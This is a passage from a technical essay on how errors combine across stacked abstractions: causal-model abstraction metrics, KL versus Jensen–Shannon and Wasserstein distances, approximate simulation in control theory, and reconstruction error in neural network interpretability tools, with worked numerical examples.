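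## When errors add, multiply or shrink along a chain

Most results on how error grows with the number of links in a stack follow from one short calculation. Suppose every model in the stack makes a prediction, and every link has a rule for translating predictions from one level to the next. Let e(n), the error at level n, be the distance between that level's prediction and the ground model's prediction translated up through all n links.

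Two things contribute to e(n). The model at level n differs from the translated prediction of the model just below it by at most ε. The model below was already off by e(n−1), and translation can stretch that inherited error by a factor of up to K. Therefore

e(n) ≤ K · e(n−1) + ε.

The ground model has no error, so applying this n times gives

e(n) ≤ ε · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

Suppose each link adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the error it receives by at most K. With ε = 0.01 and ten links, the bound on the total error is about 0.02 if K is 0.5, 0.10 if K is 1 and 1.13 if K is 1.5. When K is below 1, the total never exceeds ε/(1−K), however many links there are. When K is 1, the errors add, and when K is above 1, they multiply. In that last case the earliest links contribute most to the bound, because every later link can multiply their errors again. With K = 1.5, the first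 of ten links contributes 0.38 and the last contributes 0.01, so halving the first link's error reduces the bound almost forty times as much as halving the last link's.

The simulation lemma has the same form, with time steps in place of links and γ in place of K. Tao and colleagues' bound for moving a policy down a stack one link at a time also has this form. Its K is 19 when γ = 0.9, which is why the bound grew so fast.

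The calculation requires an error measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so that the two contributions can be summed, and a known limit K on how much translation stretches a difference. If K is at most 1, the translation is non-expansive, and the total error is at most the sum of the links' errors.

### Stretching in time and in space

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the rule for errors along the process, measured by the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance. The largest one-step error, Δ, replaces ε. K can be the smaller of the model's and the real environment's stretching factors, because the proof compares both with a hybrid that follows one of them for the first n−1 steps and the other for the last, and either order works.

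The error can equal the bound. Suppose the true system multiplies a number by K at every step, and the model multiplies it by K and then adds Δ. If both start from the same number, the gap after n steps is Δ · (1 + K + … + K^(n−1)).

Asadi and colleagues also bound the resulting value gap for a process with a single action and a model with correct rewards. If rewards change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the gap is at most γΔ/((1−γ)(1−γK)). With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 99 for K = 1 but only 9.1 for K = 0.9. It drops because the dynamics pull nearby states together when K = 0.9, which reduces the horizon factor 1/(1−γK) from 100 to about 9.2.

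In ordinary environments K is often above 1. Asadi and colleagues give an example of a grid with obstacles where K is 2. Two cells, one directly above the other, start one move apart. If an obstacle blocks a move to the right from one cell but not from the other, the resulting positions are two moves apart.

Abstraction maps also stretch distances. In the office building, two cells on either side of a wall are one cell apart, but the centres of their rooms are ten cells apart. If we measure the distance between rooms from centre to centre, the map from cells to rooms can stretch an error tenfold. It also sends opposite corners of a room, which are 18 moves apart, to the same point. The map therefore removes most errors and enlarges a few, and K reflects only the worst case.

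Total variation distance gives a different K for the same map. "The robot is in room 12" means that the robot is in one of a hundred particular cells. So if two distributions over cells never differ by more than 0.01 on any event, they can't differ by more than 0.01 on any event about rooms. The same reasoning applies to every possible map, so K is always 1 under this measure. How errors appear to behave along a stack therefore depends largely on the measure used.

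### Causal models and interventions

Causal models provide the clearest test of both conditions. A causal model has variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a mechanism for each variable that gives its probabilities given the values of its direct causes. In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) use a toy example in which environmental stress affects smoking, and both affect lung cancer.

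The intervention do(smoking = yes) replaces the mechanism for smoking with a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism alone. This is different from observing that someone smokes. An observed smoker may be more likely than other people to live under stress, which has its own effect on cancer. Someone an experimenter assigns to smoke is no more likely to live under stress than anyone else.

A causal abstraction has to translate interventions as well as observations. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021), each variable of the simpler model stands for a group of variables in the detailed one, and a measurement function computes its value from theirs. Each intervention on the simpler model's variable corresponds to a probability distribution over interventions on the group.

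That distribution matters because one simple intervention can have many detailed versions. Total cholesterol combines a low-density and a high-density part, and different diets can change the total in different ways. "Set total cholesterol to this level" has a fairly definite meaning if researchers have only used a few diets with similar effects, but if any diet is allowed, the consequences of the intervention vary and the abstraction error goes up.

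Rischel and Weichwald measure the error of a link by comparing two predictions for each intervention on the simple model. The first comes directly from the simple model. For the second, they draw a matching intervention on the detailed model, run that model and convert the results with the measurement function. The link's error is the largest distance between the two predictions over all interventions. If every link has zero error, so does the whole stack, as with bisimulation. Rischel and Weichwald credit a version of this zero-error result to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and set out to extend it to links that are slightly wrong.

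### Two air conditioners

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is probably the most common way to compare a distribution P with an approximation Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q, with outcomes weighted by their probability under P. Rischel and Weichwald show that it is a poor choice for measuring error in stacked abstractions.

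One example is a room with two air conditioners. Each has settings from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and the temperature also runs from 1 to 100. When both machines are set to 100, the probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n². When only the first is at 100, the probability is proportional to 1/n³. At any other setting of the first machine, the probability is proportional to 1/100^n, so the temperature is nearly always 1.

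The first link removes the second machine's influence on the temperature by averaging over its settings. The second link does the same for the first machine. When both machines are set to 100, the ground model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, the middle model 17% and the top model 1.2%.

The KL divergence is 0.22 from the ground model to the middle model and 0.39 from the middle model to the top. From the ground model to the top it is 1.52, well above the maximum of 0.61 that would hold if errors added.

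The excess comes from a change in the weights. The composite error is the first link's 0.22 plus the average log ratio between the middle and top models. When we measure the second link on its own, we take that average under the middle model, where temperatures above 1 are fairly rare, and get 0.39. For the composite, we take it under the ground model, where those temperatures are more than twice as common and often much higher, and get 1.30. Measuring the second link on its own therefore gives little weight to the outcomes that the first link made too rare.

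The composite error can exceed any fixed multiple of the link errors. Rischel and Weichwald start their proof from three distributions over the positive whole numbers, with probabilities proportional to 1/x² at the bottom of the stack, 1/x³ in the middle and 1/2^x at the top. The divergence is finite for each link but infinite for the composite, because the log ratio grows in proportion to x while the weights fall only as 1/x², so the terms of the sum shrink only as 1/x. By blending the distributions, they bring both link errors arbitrarily close to zero while the composite error stays infinite. Cutting the distributions off at a large number then gives finite models with tiny link errors and an arbitrarily large composite error.

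### The same stack under four measures

Applying other measures to the air conditioners gives a much calmer picture:

| Measure | First link | Second link | Sum | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Total variation distance | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Wasserstein distance, in units of temperature | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

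The top model gives a 1.2% chance to something that happens 39% of the time, which would be disastrous for someone setting insurance premiums. KL rightly reflects this because it heavily penalises treating a common event as nearly impossible. But we can't infer the KL of the whole chain from the KL of each link.

Recorded KL errors are still somewhat useful, because Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2). This gives limits of 0.33 and 0.44 for the two links. Total variation distances do add, so the composite distance is at most 0.77. The true distance is 0.38, so the bound is loose but still informative.

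Rischel and Weichwald prefer the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between two distributions, then draws an outcome from the chosen one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information the outcome gives about the coin flip. It equals the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint. The midpoint gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so no log ratio can exceed ln 2 and the divergence can't explode.

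The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of this divergence, and the square root is necessary. Without it, the air conditioners would have link errors of about 0.04 and 0.05. The composite error would be 0.14, which is more than the sum of the link errors, so the divergence doesn't add either.

The proof that the distances add needs only the two conditions from the start, the triangle inequality and non-expansiveness. The triangle inequality is a known property of the distance. For non-expansiveness, processing the outcome before showing it to someone who is guessing the coin can't add information about the coin, so converting results from one level to the next never increases the distance. Choosing the detailed intervention at random doesn't increase it either. Even a guesser who knew which intervention was chosen would learn no more than in the worst single case, which the error already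 covers.

Across two links, the composite error is at most the sum of the links' errors. The top model's prediction differs from the middle model's prediction, translated up, by at most the second link's error. The middle model's prediction differs from the translated ground model's by at most the first link's error, and translating both to the top level can't enlarge that difference. Adding the two bounds gives the result, and the argument extends to any number of links.

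A summed error bound can still become useless in a fairly short stack. With natural logarithms, which the air conditioner figures use, the Jensen–Shannon distance is at most √(ln 2), or about 0.83. If each link has an error of 0.2, the sum exceeds that maximum from the fifth link on, so the bound rules nothing out. Modest errors give much smaller distances. In the toy model of Zennaro and colleagues, the probability of cancer is 0.12 without smoking and 0.62 with it. An abstract model that puts these at 0.20 and 0.70 has an error of about 0.077, and ten such links would give a bound of 0.77.

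Zennaro and colleagues also warn against minimising this error alone. An abstraction that collapses every variable to a single constant value makes no wrong predictions, so its error is zero. A stack of such abstractions also has zero error, but it is useless. They propose a second score, for information loss, which compares the detailed model's joint distribution with the best reconstruction possible from the abstract one. Dropping stress from the smoking model while keeping the correct cancer probabilities gives an error of zero and an information loss of about 0.44.

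### Distances between outcomes

Like total variation, the Jensen–Shannon distance does not depend on how far apart two outcomes are, and KL can be even worse. Asadi and colleagues describe an environment that randomly adds or subtracts a number c₁ and a model that randomly adds or subtracts c₂. If the possible results don't overlap, KL is infinite even when c₁ and c₂ are nearly equal, whereas the Wasserstein distance is only |c₁ − c₂|.

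However, Wasserstein errors add only if translation between levels doesn't increase distances. Rischel and Weichwald give a minimal counterexample. Suppose a variable has two possible values at distance 1, and one model is certain of the first value while another is certain of the second. The error is 1. If both predictions are then passed unchanged to a higher level that has the same two values but puts them at distance 2, the error doubles. Wasserstein errors added up for the air conditioners because every level used the same temperature scale.

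The usual remedy is to allow only non-expansive translations. This requires someone to choose the distances and decide, for example, whether "mildly ill" and "seriously ill" should be as far apart as "well" and "mildly ill". Rischel and Weichwald object that a designer would have to settle such questions for newly invented high-level variables. They add that someone who knows the task well enough to choose the distances could instead test the abstract model directly on the task.

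Both points have merit, but the second assumes that the top model can be tested on the task, which may not be possible in a tall stack. When all the levels share a natural scale, such as money, metres or reward, the Wasserstein distance seems the better choice. It keeps small errors small, and non-expansiveness is easy to check. Bisimulation metrics provide such a scale because their distances come from differences in reward.

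### From the stack to the real world

Additive errors also help when the ground model is uncertain. Rischel and Weichwald describe a game for measuring how far a model is from reality. One player chooses an intervention and flips a coin. Depending on the result, they either carry out the intervention in the real world and measure the outcome, or draw an outcome from the model. The other player sees the intervention and the outcome and states a probability that the outcome came from the real world. Under a suitable scoring rule, the second player's best possible average score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model and reality.

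If experiments of this kind show that the ground model is 0.10 from reality, and the errors of the links above it add up to 0.05, then the top model is within 0.15 of reality, and no further experiments are needed to establish this. This assumes that measuring a high-level variable means measuring its low-level group and applying the function, and likewise for interventions. Rischel and Weichwald state this assumption informally, and in practice the argument is most likely to fail there. For example, a clinic that prescribes diets outside the original range is no longer carrying out the intervention that the abstraction describes.

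### Comparing every step with one distribution

Errors measured by KL divergence can add if every comparison starts from the same distribution. Wentworth and Lorell develop rules on this basis in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. A Bayes net is a diagram of arrows between variables. A distribution P satisfies the diagram if each variable depends on the earlier ones only through those with arrows pointing into it. To measure how closely P satisfies a diagram, they rebuild the distribution from P's conditional probabilities, keeping only the dependencies the diagram allows, and take the KL divergence from P to the result.

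Suppose P satisfies one diagram to within ε₁ and another, over the same variables, to within ε₂, and that some ordering of the variables fits the arrows in both. The "Frankenstein rule" lets us build a third diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from either of the first two. P then satisfies the new diagram to within ε₁ + ε₂. This bound holds because each diagram's error is a sum of nonnegative terms, one per variable. The new diagram takes each variable's term from one of the original two, so its error can't exceed the sum of theirs.

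Another rule applies when combining two models that share some variables, such as a model of a control system and a model of its surroundings that both include the sensors and motors. If each model holds to within its own tolerance, and the two sides interact only through the shared variables to within a third tolerance, the combined model holds to within the sum of all three.

These steps never compare one approximation with the next, and the weights in every average come from P, so the shift in weights that caused trouble with the air conditioners can't occur. We can check this by treating the two air conditioner simplifications as statements about the ground model's own distribution, with all settings equally likely. Removing the second machine's influence then gives an error of about 0.00002, removing the first machine's gives about 0.0044, and removing both gives exactly the sum of the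 two errors.

Those numbers are tiny because both machines are at 100 only once in ten thousand cases, so the setting in which the top model fails badly hardly affects the average. KL errors measured from one distribution add, but they describe typical behaviour under that distribution, and an intervention may put the system in a state that almost never occurs under it. Measuring every error from the ground distribution also requires access to that distribution at every level, which is close to the end-to-end check that people build stacks to avoid.

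Adding errors can also overstate the total, because a long derivation may count the same error more than once. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The paper's general theorem then implies that knowing the bias would leave at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. This bound counts the 0.058 bits twice, once for each batch, although the first batch determines its own majority exactly. Tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

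The same theorem gives a poor bound for 1,000 rolls of a die if we treat each roll as a separate observation, because the bound grows with the number of observations. Wentworth and Lorell expect a much better bound if we treat the same rolls as two batches of 500. A large total bound at the top of a stack may therefore mean that the abstraction is bad, or only that we used too many small steps to calculate the bound.

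### When errors cancel

The sum of the distances gives the total error in the worst case, when every link shifts the prediction the same way. In the air conditioner example, both links lower the probability of a temperature above 1, by 22 and then 16 percentage points, so nothing cancels and the total variation distances add exactly.

If links err in different directions, the total error can be much smaller. Suppose each link shifts a prediction up or down by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the shifts are independent, their variances add, so the total over n links has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. With σ = 0.01, ten links typically produce an error of about 0.03. A hundred links produce about 0.1, compared with 1 if every link erred by 0.01 in the same direction.

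Systematic errors have the same sign at every link, so they add without cancelling. If each of n links has a bias of μ and an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the total bias is nμ, while the random part grows only as σ√n. The bias is therefore larger once n exceeds (σ/μ)². If μ is a tenth of σ, the two are equal after a hundred links.

Correlation between links has a similar effect. If every pair of shifts has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

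σ · √(n(1 + (n−1)ρ)).

If a hundred links each add an error with standard deviation 0.01, the total error has standard deviation 0.1 when the errors are independent, but 0.33 when every pair has correlation ρ = 0.1. With correlated errors, the total for long chains grows roughly in proportion to the number of links. Wentworth and Lorell's post on Bayes nets gives an example of how such correlation arises. On an assembly line, a hole drilled slightly off at one step can make a part fit badly at the next, and a simple chain of arrows describes this well. But the chain leaves out shared causes such as a day of intermittent power cuts, which raises the chance of error at every step at once.

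In most stacks of abstractions that people build by hand, error probably grows faster than the square root of the number of levels, because much of it is systematic. Sampling noise is independent between links if each link uses fresh data, but links that use the same dataset share its quirks. Leaving out a variable causes systematic error, and people tend to leave out rare events, weak influences and interactions between parts at every level. Planning adds a further bias towards whatever the model overrates.

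In a short stack, independence between errors helps little when the goal is a guarantee on the total error rather than a typical figure. Suppose each of ten links has an independent error of at most 0.01 in size, with an average of zero. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the total stays below 0.086 with 95% probability, compared with a worst case of 0.10. For a hundred links, the figures are 0.27 and 1.

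Independence also doesn't help much when each link amplifies the error it inherits, because the total error still grows exponentially. With K = 1.5, ten links and σ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is 0.52, compared with a worst case of 1.13.

### Approximate simulation in control theory

Control engineers have an additive result that also covers errors over time. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, study systems with measurable outputs, such as a robot's position. One system approximately simulates another with precision δ if it can match every move the other makes, indefinitely, while their outputs never differ by more than δ.

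If B approximately simulates A with precision δ, and C approximately simulates B with precision δ′, then C approximately simulates A with precision δ + δ′. To prove this, Girard and Pappas pair a state of A with a state of C whenever some state of B matches both. B can match any transition of A, and C can match B's transition. By the triangle inequality, the outputs of paired states are at most δ + δ′ apart. Girard and Pappas note that the relation is not transitive for a fixed precision, which is also true of ε-bisimulation.

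Two ε-bisimilar processes can behave more and more differently over time, whereas δ limits the gap for the entire run, which makes it harder to obtain. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.01 metres hits the robot at every step, the simplified model leaves it out, and the robot's steering removes a tenth of any deviation each time. The recursion with K = 0.9 then keeps the gap below 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.1 metres, forever. If deviations doubled at each step instead, there would be no finite δ to add.

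Girard and Pappas developed the theory to verify safety. Suppose a first simplification of the robot has a precision of 0.10 metres and a second 0.05 metres. If an engineer shows that the top model always stays more than 0.15 metres, the sum of the two, from the stairs, then the robot in the ground model can never reach them, even though nobody has searched the ground model's paths.

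## Errors averaged over interventions in causal models

Errors in causal models add along a stack if each link's error is the largest over all interventions, as Rischel and Weichwald proved for the Jensen–Shannon distance. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) takes this maximum over every choice of which variables to set and which to observe. A model with ten variables has 57,002 such choices, each covering many combinations of values. The maximum is therefore rarely practical to measure, so researchers usually test a sample of interventions and report the average error.

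An average error of 0.01 can mean that a link is off by 0.01 on every intervention, or that it is off by 1 on one intervention in a hundred and exact on the rest. The difference matters in a stack because the models above the link determine which interventions it has to handle.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) defines an average of this kind, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). As in Rischel and Weichwald's measure, each trial compares the simple model's result for one intervention with the translated result of a matching intervention on the detailed model. In an adding circuit, for example, setting a two-bit number to 3 matches setting both of its wires to 1.

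The CAE is the average distance over many trials. If both models are deterministic and their outcomes are discrete, the total variation distance is 0 when they agree and 1 when they don't, so the CAE is the share of interventions on which the simple model is wrong.

This is the top-down version. In the bottom-up version, the researchers draw the detailed intervention first and translate it upwards. If one version gives zero, so does the other. Otherwise, their values can differ because they sample different interventions.

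Most explanations leave out many of the system's variables, which amounts to claiming that those variables have no effect on the behaviour in question. The CAE tests this claim in some trials by overwriting the left-out variables with random values while changing nothing in the simple model. Any resulting shift in the outcome counts as error.

One of their test cases shows why this is necessary. The explanation is a single causal chain from X to M to Y. In the detailed system, Y is 1 if M is 1 or if two variables left out of the explanation, a and b, differ. They differ only when something disturbs them, so the explanation looks perfect until someone randomises them.

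### Ten systems with known explanations

To compare ways of judging explanations, Méloux and colleagues assembled ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a processor chip and a small neural network compiled from a sorting program. They also created cases where the explanation was incorrect, for example by changing the explanation or adding noise to the system. They then tried over thirty metrics, counting a metric as good if it gave a correct explanation at most 0.10 and an incorrect one at least 0.15.

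Some metrics compare outputs in normal operation, and others compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs. A third group measures how well the explanation's variables match the information inside the system. None of these reliably separated correct explanations from incorrect ones; only some of the metrics based on interventions did.

In another test case, a system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. An incorrect explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so comparing inputs and final outputs cannot distinguish them. But anyone who builds a further level on the incorrect explanation's m starts from a value 50% too high.

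The CAE was the only metric to catch all six of the subtle failures that the researchers built by hand. Without the test of left-out variables, it missed two of them. The evidence for that test comes mainly from these hand-built cases, since at most two of the ten systems have any left-out variables to randomise. (The paper's appendices disagree about one of the two.)

About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the incorrect explanations, though the gas needed more. Rarer errors take more interventions to find. Méloux and colleagues checked this on compiled networks that rank the items in a list, using an explanation that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, as expected from the error's rarity. Testers need about 3/p trials for a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects a share p of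 interventions. For an error on 1% of interventions, that is about 300 trials. With 30, they would miss it 74% of the time.

### When average errors add

Méloux and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, average errors add at most linearly along a chain. For a ground model, a middle model and a top model, with distances measured in total variation,

CAE(ground → top) ≤ CAE(ground → middle) + CAE(middle → top).

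The proof applies the earlier argument for worst-case errors to a single trial. We draw an intervention on the top model, a matching one on the middle model and a matching one on the ground model. Total variation meets both conditions for errors to add, so the composite error in that trial is at most the sum of the two links' errors. Averaging over trials gives the proposition.

In these trials, the interventions on the middle model all come down from the top model, but the recorded error of the lower link is an average over whatever interventions its testers chose. For the averaging step, Méloux and colleagues assume that the two sets of interventions have the same distribution, so the lower link's average error in the trials equals its recorded error. In the bottom-up version, the upper link's test interventions must instead have the same distribution as those that come up from the ground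 model.

A worst-case error needs no such assumption if it covers every intervention that the next link could produce.

The proposition also depends on the choice of distance. For KL divergence, Méloux and colleagues need an extra term, which they can bound only if the logarithms of certain probability ratios are bounded. They say the qualitative conclusion is unchanged, but the extra term can be much larger than the errors. If both links have a KL error of 0.01 and those logarithms never exceed 1 in absolute value, the extra term can reach 0.14, seven times the sum of the two errors.

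### Interventions that land where the link is wrong

Suppose a pumping station has a valve with 100 settings, from fully shut to fully open. When the valve is fully shut, a pipe bursts, but the middle model predicts that it will hold. The model is right at the other 99 settings. If testers try every setting equally often, they record an average error of 0.01.

Now suppose that people use the top model only to plan emergency shut-downs, and that every shut-down translates into "valve fully shut". The top model predicts that the pipe will hold, as the middle model does, so the upper link has an error of zero. The recorded errors add up to 0.01, but the top model is wrong every time, so the composite error is 1.

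The problem can arise even if testers test all settings equally often at every level. Suppose the top model has two settings, "shut" and "open", and "open" covers the other 99 valve settings. Half of the tests on the top model then involve a shut valve, compared with 1% of the tests on the middle model, and the composite error is 0.5. Méloux and colleagues rule this out by requiring that testing be uniform at every level and that each high-level value stand for the same number of low-level ones. Many useful abstractions don't meet the second requirement, because they keep a rare but important case separate and group the ordinary ones together.

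We can work out how bad the mismatch can get. Let W be the largest factor by which any intervention becomes more common when it comes from the level above than it was in the link's own tests. The link's average error can then grow by at most a factor of W, which is 100 in the first valve example and 50 in the second. In a stack of n links, the interventions can become more concentrated at every step down, so if every link has a recorded error of ε, the composite error is at most

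ε · (1 + W + W² + … + W^(n−1)).

This is the sum from the general calculation for chains, with W in place of the stretching factor K. Unlike K, W can't be below 1, because no change of distribution makes every intervention rarer. With ε = 0.01 and W = 2, the bound for five links is 0.31, compared with 0.05 if the interventions match. Average errors can therefore multiply even under total variation, which no translation can stretch.

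The gas example in the benchmark shows how much a link's error can depend on the conditions under which it is tested. At a density of 0.05, in the simulation's units, the ideal gas law has a CAE of about 0.02 when predicting pressure from volume and temperature. Above a density of 0.45, its error is close to 1. The Van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, stays accurate at higher densities than the ideal gas law but also fails above 0.45. An engineer might test the ideal gas law on thin gas and then build a model of a compressor on top of it. Because a compressor raises the gas's density, the new model would apply the law closer to the range where it fails.

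If testers keep the error of each trial, they can correct for the mismatch later by giving more weight to the interventions the upper model produces most often. This works only if the original tests included those interventions. Otherwise, they have to retest the lower link with interventions passed down from the top. For the lowest link, that means running the ground model, and the same runs would also allow an end-to-end check.

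The benchmark contains one real stack, the MOS 6502 processor, which the researchers modelled as transistors, as logic gates and as instructions. They scored each pair of levels separately, using faults in the chip as the incorrect cases. Without faults, the levels are supposed to agree exactly, so the chip is a poor test of how small errors combine.

### When the surroundings change

A link can also fail because background conditions change, even if the interventions stay the same. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, call the distribution of a model's background noise its environment. Earlier methods learn an abstraction map for a single environment. Felekis and colleagues look for the map whose worst-case error is smallest across environments within a chosen distance of the observed one.

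For linear maps, they prove that the worst-case squared error is at most the average, over interventions, of

(z + K · r₁ + r₂)².

Here z is the mismatch between the models in the observed environment, r₁ and r₂ are the largest changes allowed in the noise of the detailed and simple models, and K is the most by which the map can stretch a change. A disturbance in the detailed model can therefore grow by up to a factor of K when it reaches the simple model. The theorem covers one map between two models. If we apply two linear maps in turn, their stretching factors multiply, so a disturbance at the bottom of a tall stack could grow at every level.

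The benefit varied widely in their experiments. In one task, the map reduced colour images of digits to 64 numbers. When the researchers added noise to all the test data, the error was about 22,200 for a map learned without an allowance for change. It fell to 215 when they set the allowance by their theory, and to 48 with the best allowance they tried. On data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 320, 297 and 268, each with a standard deviation of roughly 150. In the linear simulations, however, the map learned without an allowance was slightly better when conditions barely changed.

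The researchers also matched some detailed interventions with the wrong simple ones. In a linear simulation of lung cancer, the error was 306 for the ordinary map, 304 for the robust map with the best allowance, and 459 for the robust map with the theoretical allowance. Robustness to noise therefore gave little or no protection against these mismatches.

Their method does not solve the valve problem either, because it takes the worst case over environments but still averages over interventions with fixed weights. In every environment, the middle model of the pumping station is wrong at one setting in a hundred, so its average error stays at 0.01.

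### Zero error on every arrow

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) prove in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* that a simple model can have zero error for the effect of X on Y and for the effect of Y on Z, but still be wrong about the effect of X on Z. Testers who can't try every intervention therefore can't rely on checking one arrow of the causal diagram at a time.

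Suppose the pumping station has a switch that is on half the time, a pump that follows the switch, and an alarm that sounds whenever the switch and the pump disagree. A simple model omits the switch's direct influence on the alarm, so its only arrows run from switch to pump and from pump to alarm. If an engineer forces the pump on or off, the alarm sounds half the time, because the switch is still on half the time. The simple model therefore predicts an alarm half the time whatever the pump does, and both of its arrows have zero error when tested separately. But if the engineer sets the switch, the pump follows and the alarm never sounds, while the simple model still predicts an alarm half the time, an error of 0.5 in total variation.

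Zennaro and colleagues call this a failure of "vertical" composition, which can be misleading here because the chain runs from cause to effect within a model, so the error is along the process. They prove that errors across levels do obey the triangle inequality. The composite error can even be smaller than the first link's error, for example when the second link reverses it.

The two directions interact when a higher level removes an intermediate variable. Suppose a top model drops the pump, keeps only the switch and the alarm, and predicts that the alarm sounds half the time. It matches the model below exactly, and every test so far has found zero error. But the top model is off by 0.5 relative to the bottom model, which the tests missed because none measured the effect of the switch on the alarm in the lower link. The triangle inequality still holds, but applying it requires the lower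 link's error for that pair of variables.

Testing variables one at a time can similarly miss errors. If an alarm sounds when two independent sensors disagree, and each sensor is on half the time, then setting either sensor alone leaves the alarm sounding half the time. A model in which the alarm sounds at random half the time is correct for both tests but wrong when both sensors are set at once. Méloux and colleagues therefore set several variables together in many of their trials.

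When researchers choose an abstraction by minimising its error, covering more interventions can make it less accurate for the ones they need. In one simulation by Zennaro and colleagues, a lab wants to predict lung cancer after changes to people's environment. When the researchers minimised the worst error over all causal pairs of variables, the two models' predictions for this question differed by 22 to 28 percentage points. When they used only each variable and its direct causes, the difference was 12 to 18 points. The broader set led to a compromise between many interventions, most of which the lab didn't need, although someone who later builds on the abstraction may need them.

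### Matching every mechanism

A stricter definition of abstraction closes the gap between testing individual arrows and testing whole models. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring many existing definitions under one rule. Computing a result in the detailed model and then translating it must give the same answer as translating first and then computing in the simple model. Ordinary causal abstraction applies this rule to questions about the whole model, such as how an intervention affects the outputs. Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger version, in which each mechanism of the simple model must match some combination of mechanisms in the detailed one.

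If the pieces match in this way, anything built from them matches too. The simple model of the alarm fails the stronger test because the real alarm responds directly to the switch, and the simple model has no mechanism for this.

Lorenz and Tull require exact agreement and refer to Rischel and Weichwald for bounds on error. A bound is easy to derive for two models with the same variables. Suppose each mechanism in one model is within ε of its counterpart in the other, in total variation, for every setting of the causes it has in either model. We can turn the first model into the second by replacing one mechanism at a time, and each replacement changes the overall distribution by at most ε under any intervention. With m mechanisms, the models therefore differ by at most mε.

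This is a worst-case bound, so it adds across levels without any assumption about matching interventions. Checking it may also take far fewer tests. Ten yes-or-no variables, each left alone or set to either value, allow 59,049 possible interventions. If no variable has more than two direct causes, testers have to check at most 40 combinations of the causes' values. This advantage disappears if a variable has many direct causes, and testers must know what all the direct causes are. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy even the exact version of the condition.

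## Measured errors in interpretations of neural networks

An interpretation of a neural network is usually a stack of abstractions, and researchers have measured the error in several of the links between levels. The ground model is the network itself. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Within a layer, attention copies information from one token to another, and an MLP block, made of units called neurons, processes each token separately. The values of all these units are the network's activations.

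The best-documented stack comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave a small 18-layer language model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by a bracket and the letter N. The model correctly completed the acronym with "DAG". Their explanation has these levels:

| Level | What it contains in this example | What the link from the level below leaves out |
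|---|---|---|
| Activations | Every number the network computes for the prompt | – |
| Features | Learned units, of which about 88 are active per token on average | Whatever the features fail to reconstruct |
| Attribution graph | Active features, with arrows for their effects on one another and on the output | The causes of the attention pattern, and weak features and arrows |
| Labelled groups | "Digital", "say D_", "say DAG" and a few others | Differences between the features in a group |
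| Stated algorithm | Take the first letter of each word and join the letters | Details of the graph, and behaviour on other prompts |

Other interpretations end in a motive, such as "the model refuses because it recognises a harmful request".

### Replacing activations with features

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network whose units are easier to understand. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a small number of active features. A transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored as a tool for tracing circuits, approximates an MLP block's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of active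 features, so keeping that number small leaves some error.

The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token. If these percentages are ratios of squared lengths, as is usual, the error vector is about a third as long as the true output in the small model and nearly half as long in Haiku.

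*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) expresses the effect of such errors in terms of computing power. Inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. In a reply, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda broadly agreed but noted that converting the errors into computing power is hard to do well.

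### Error from layer to layer

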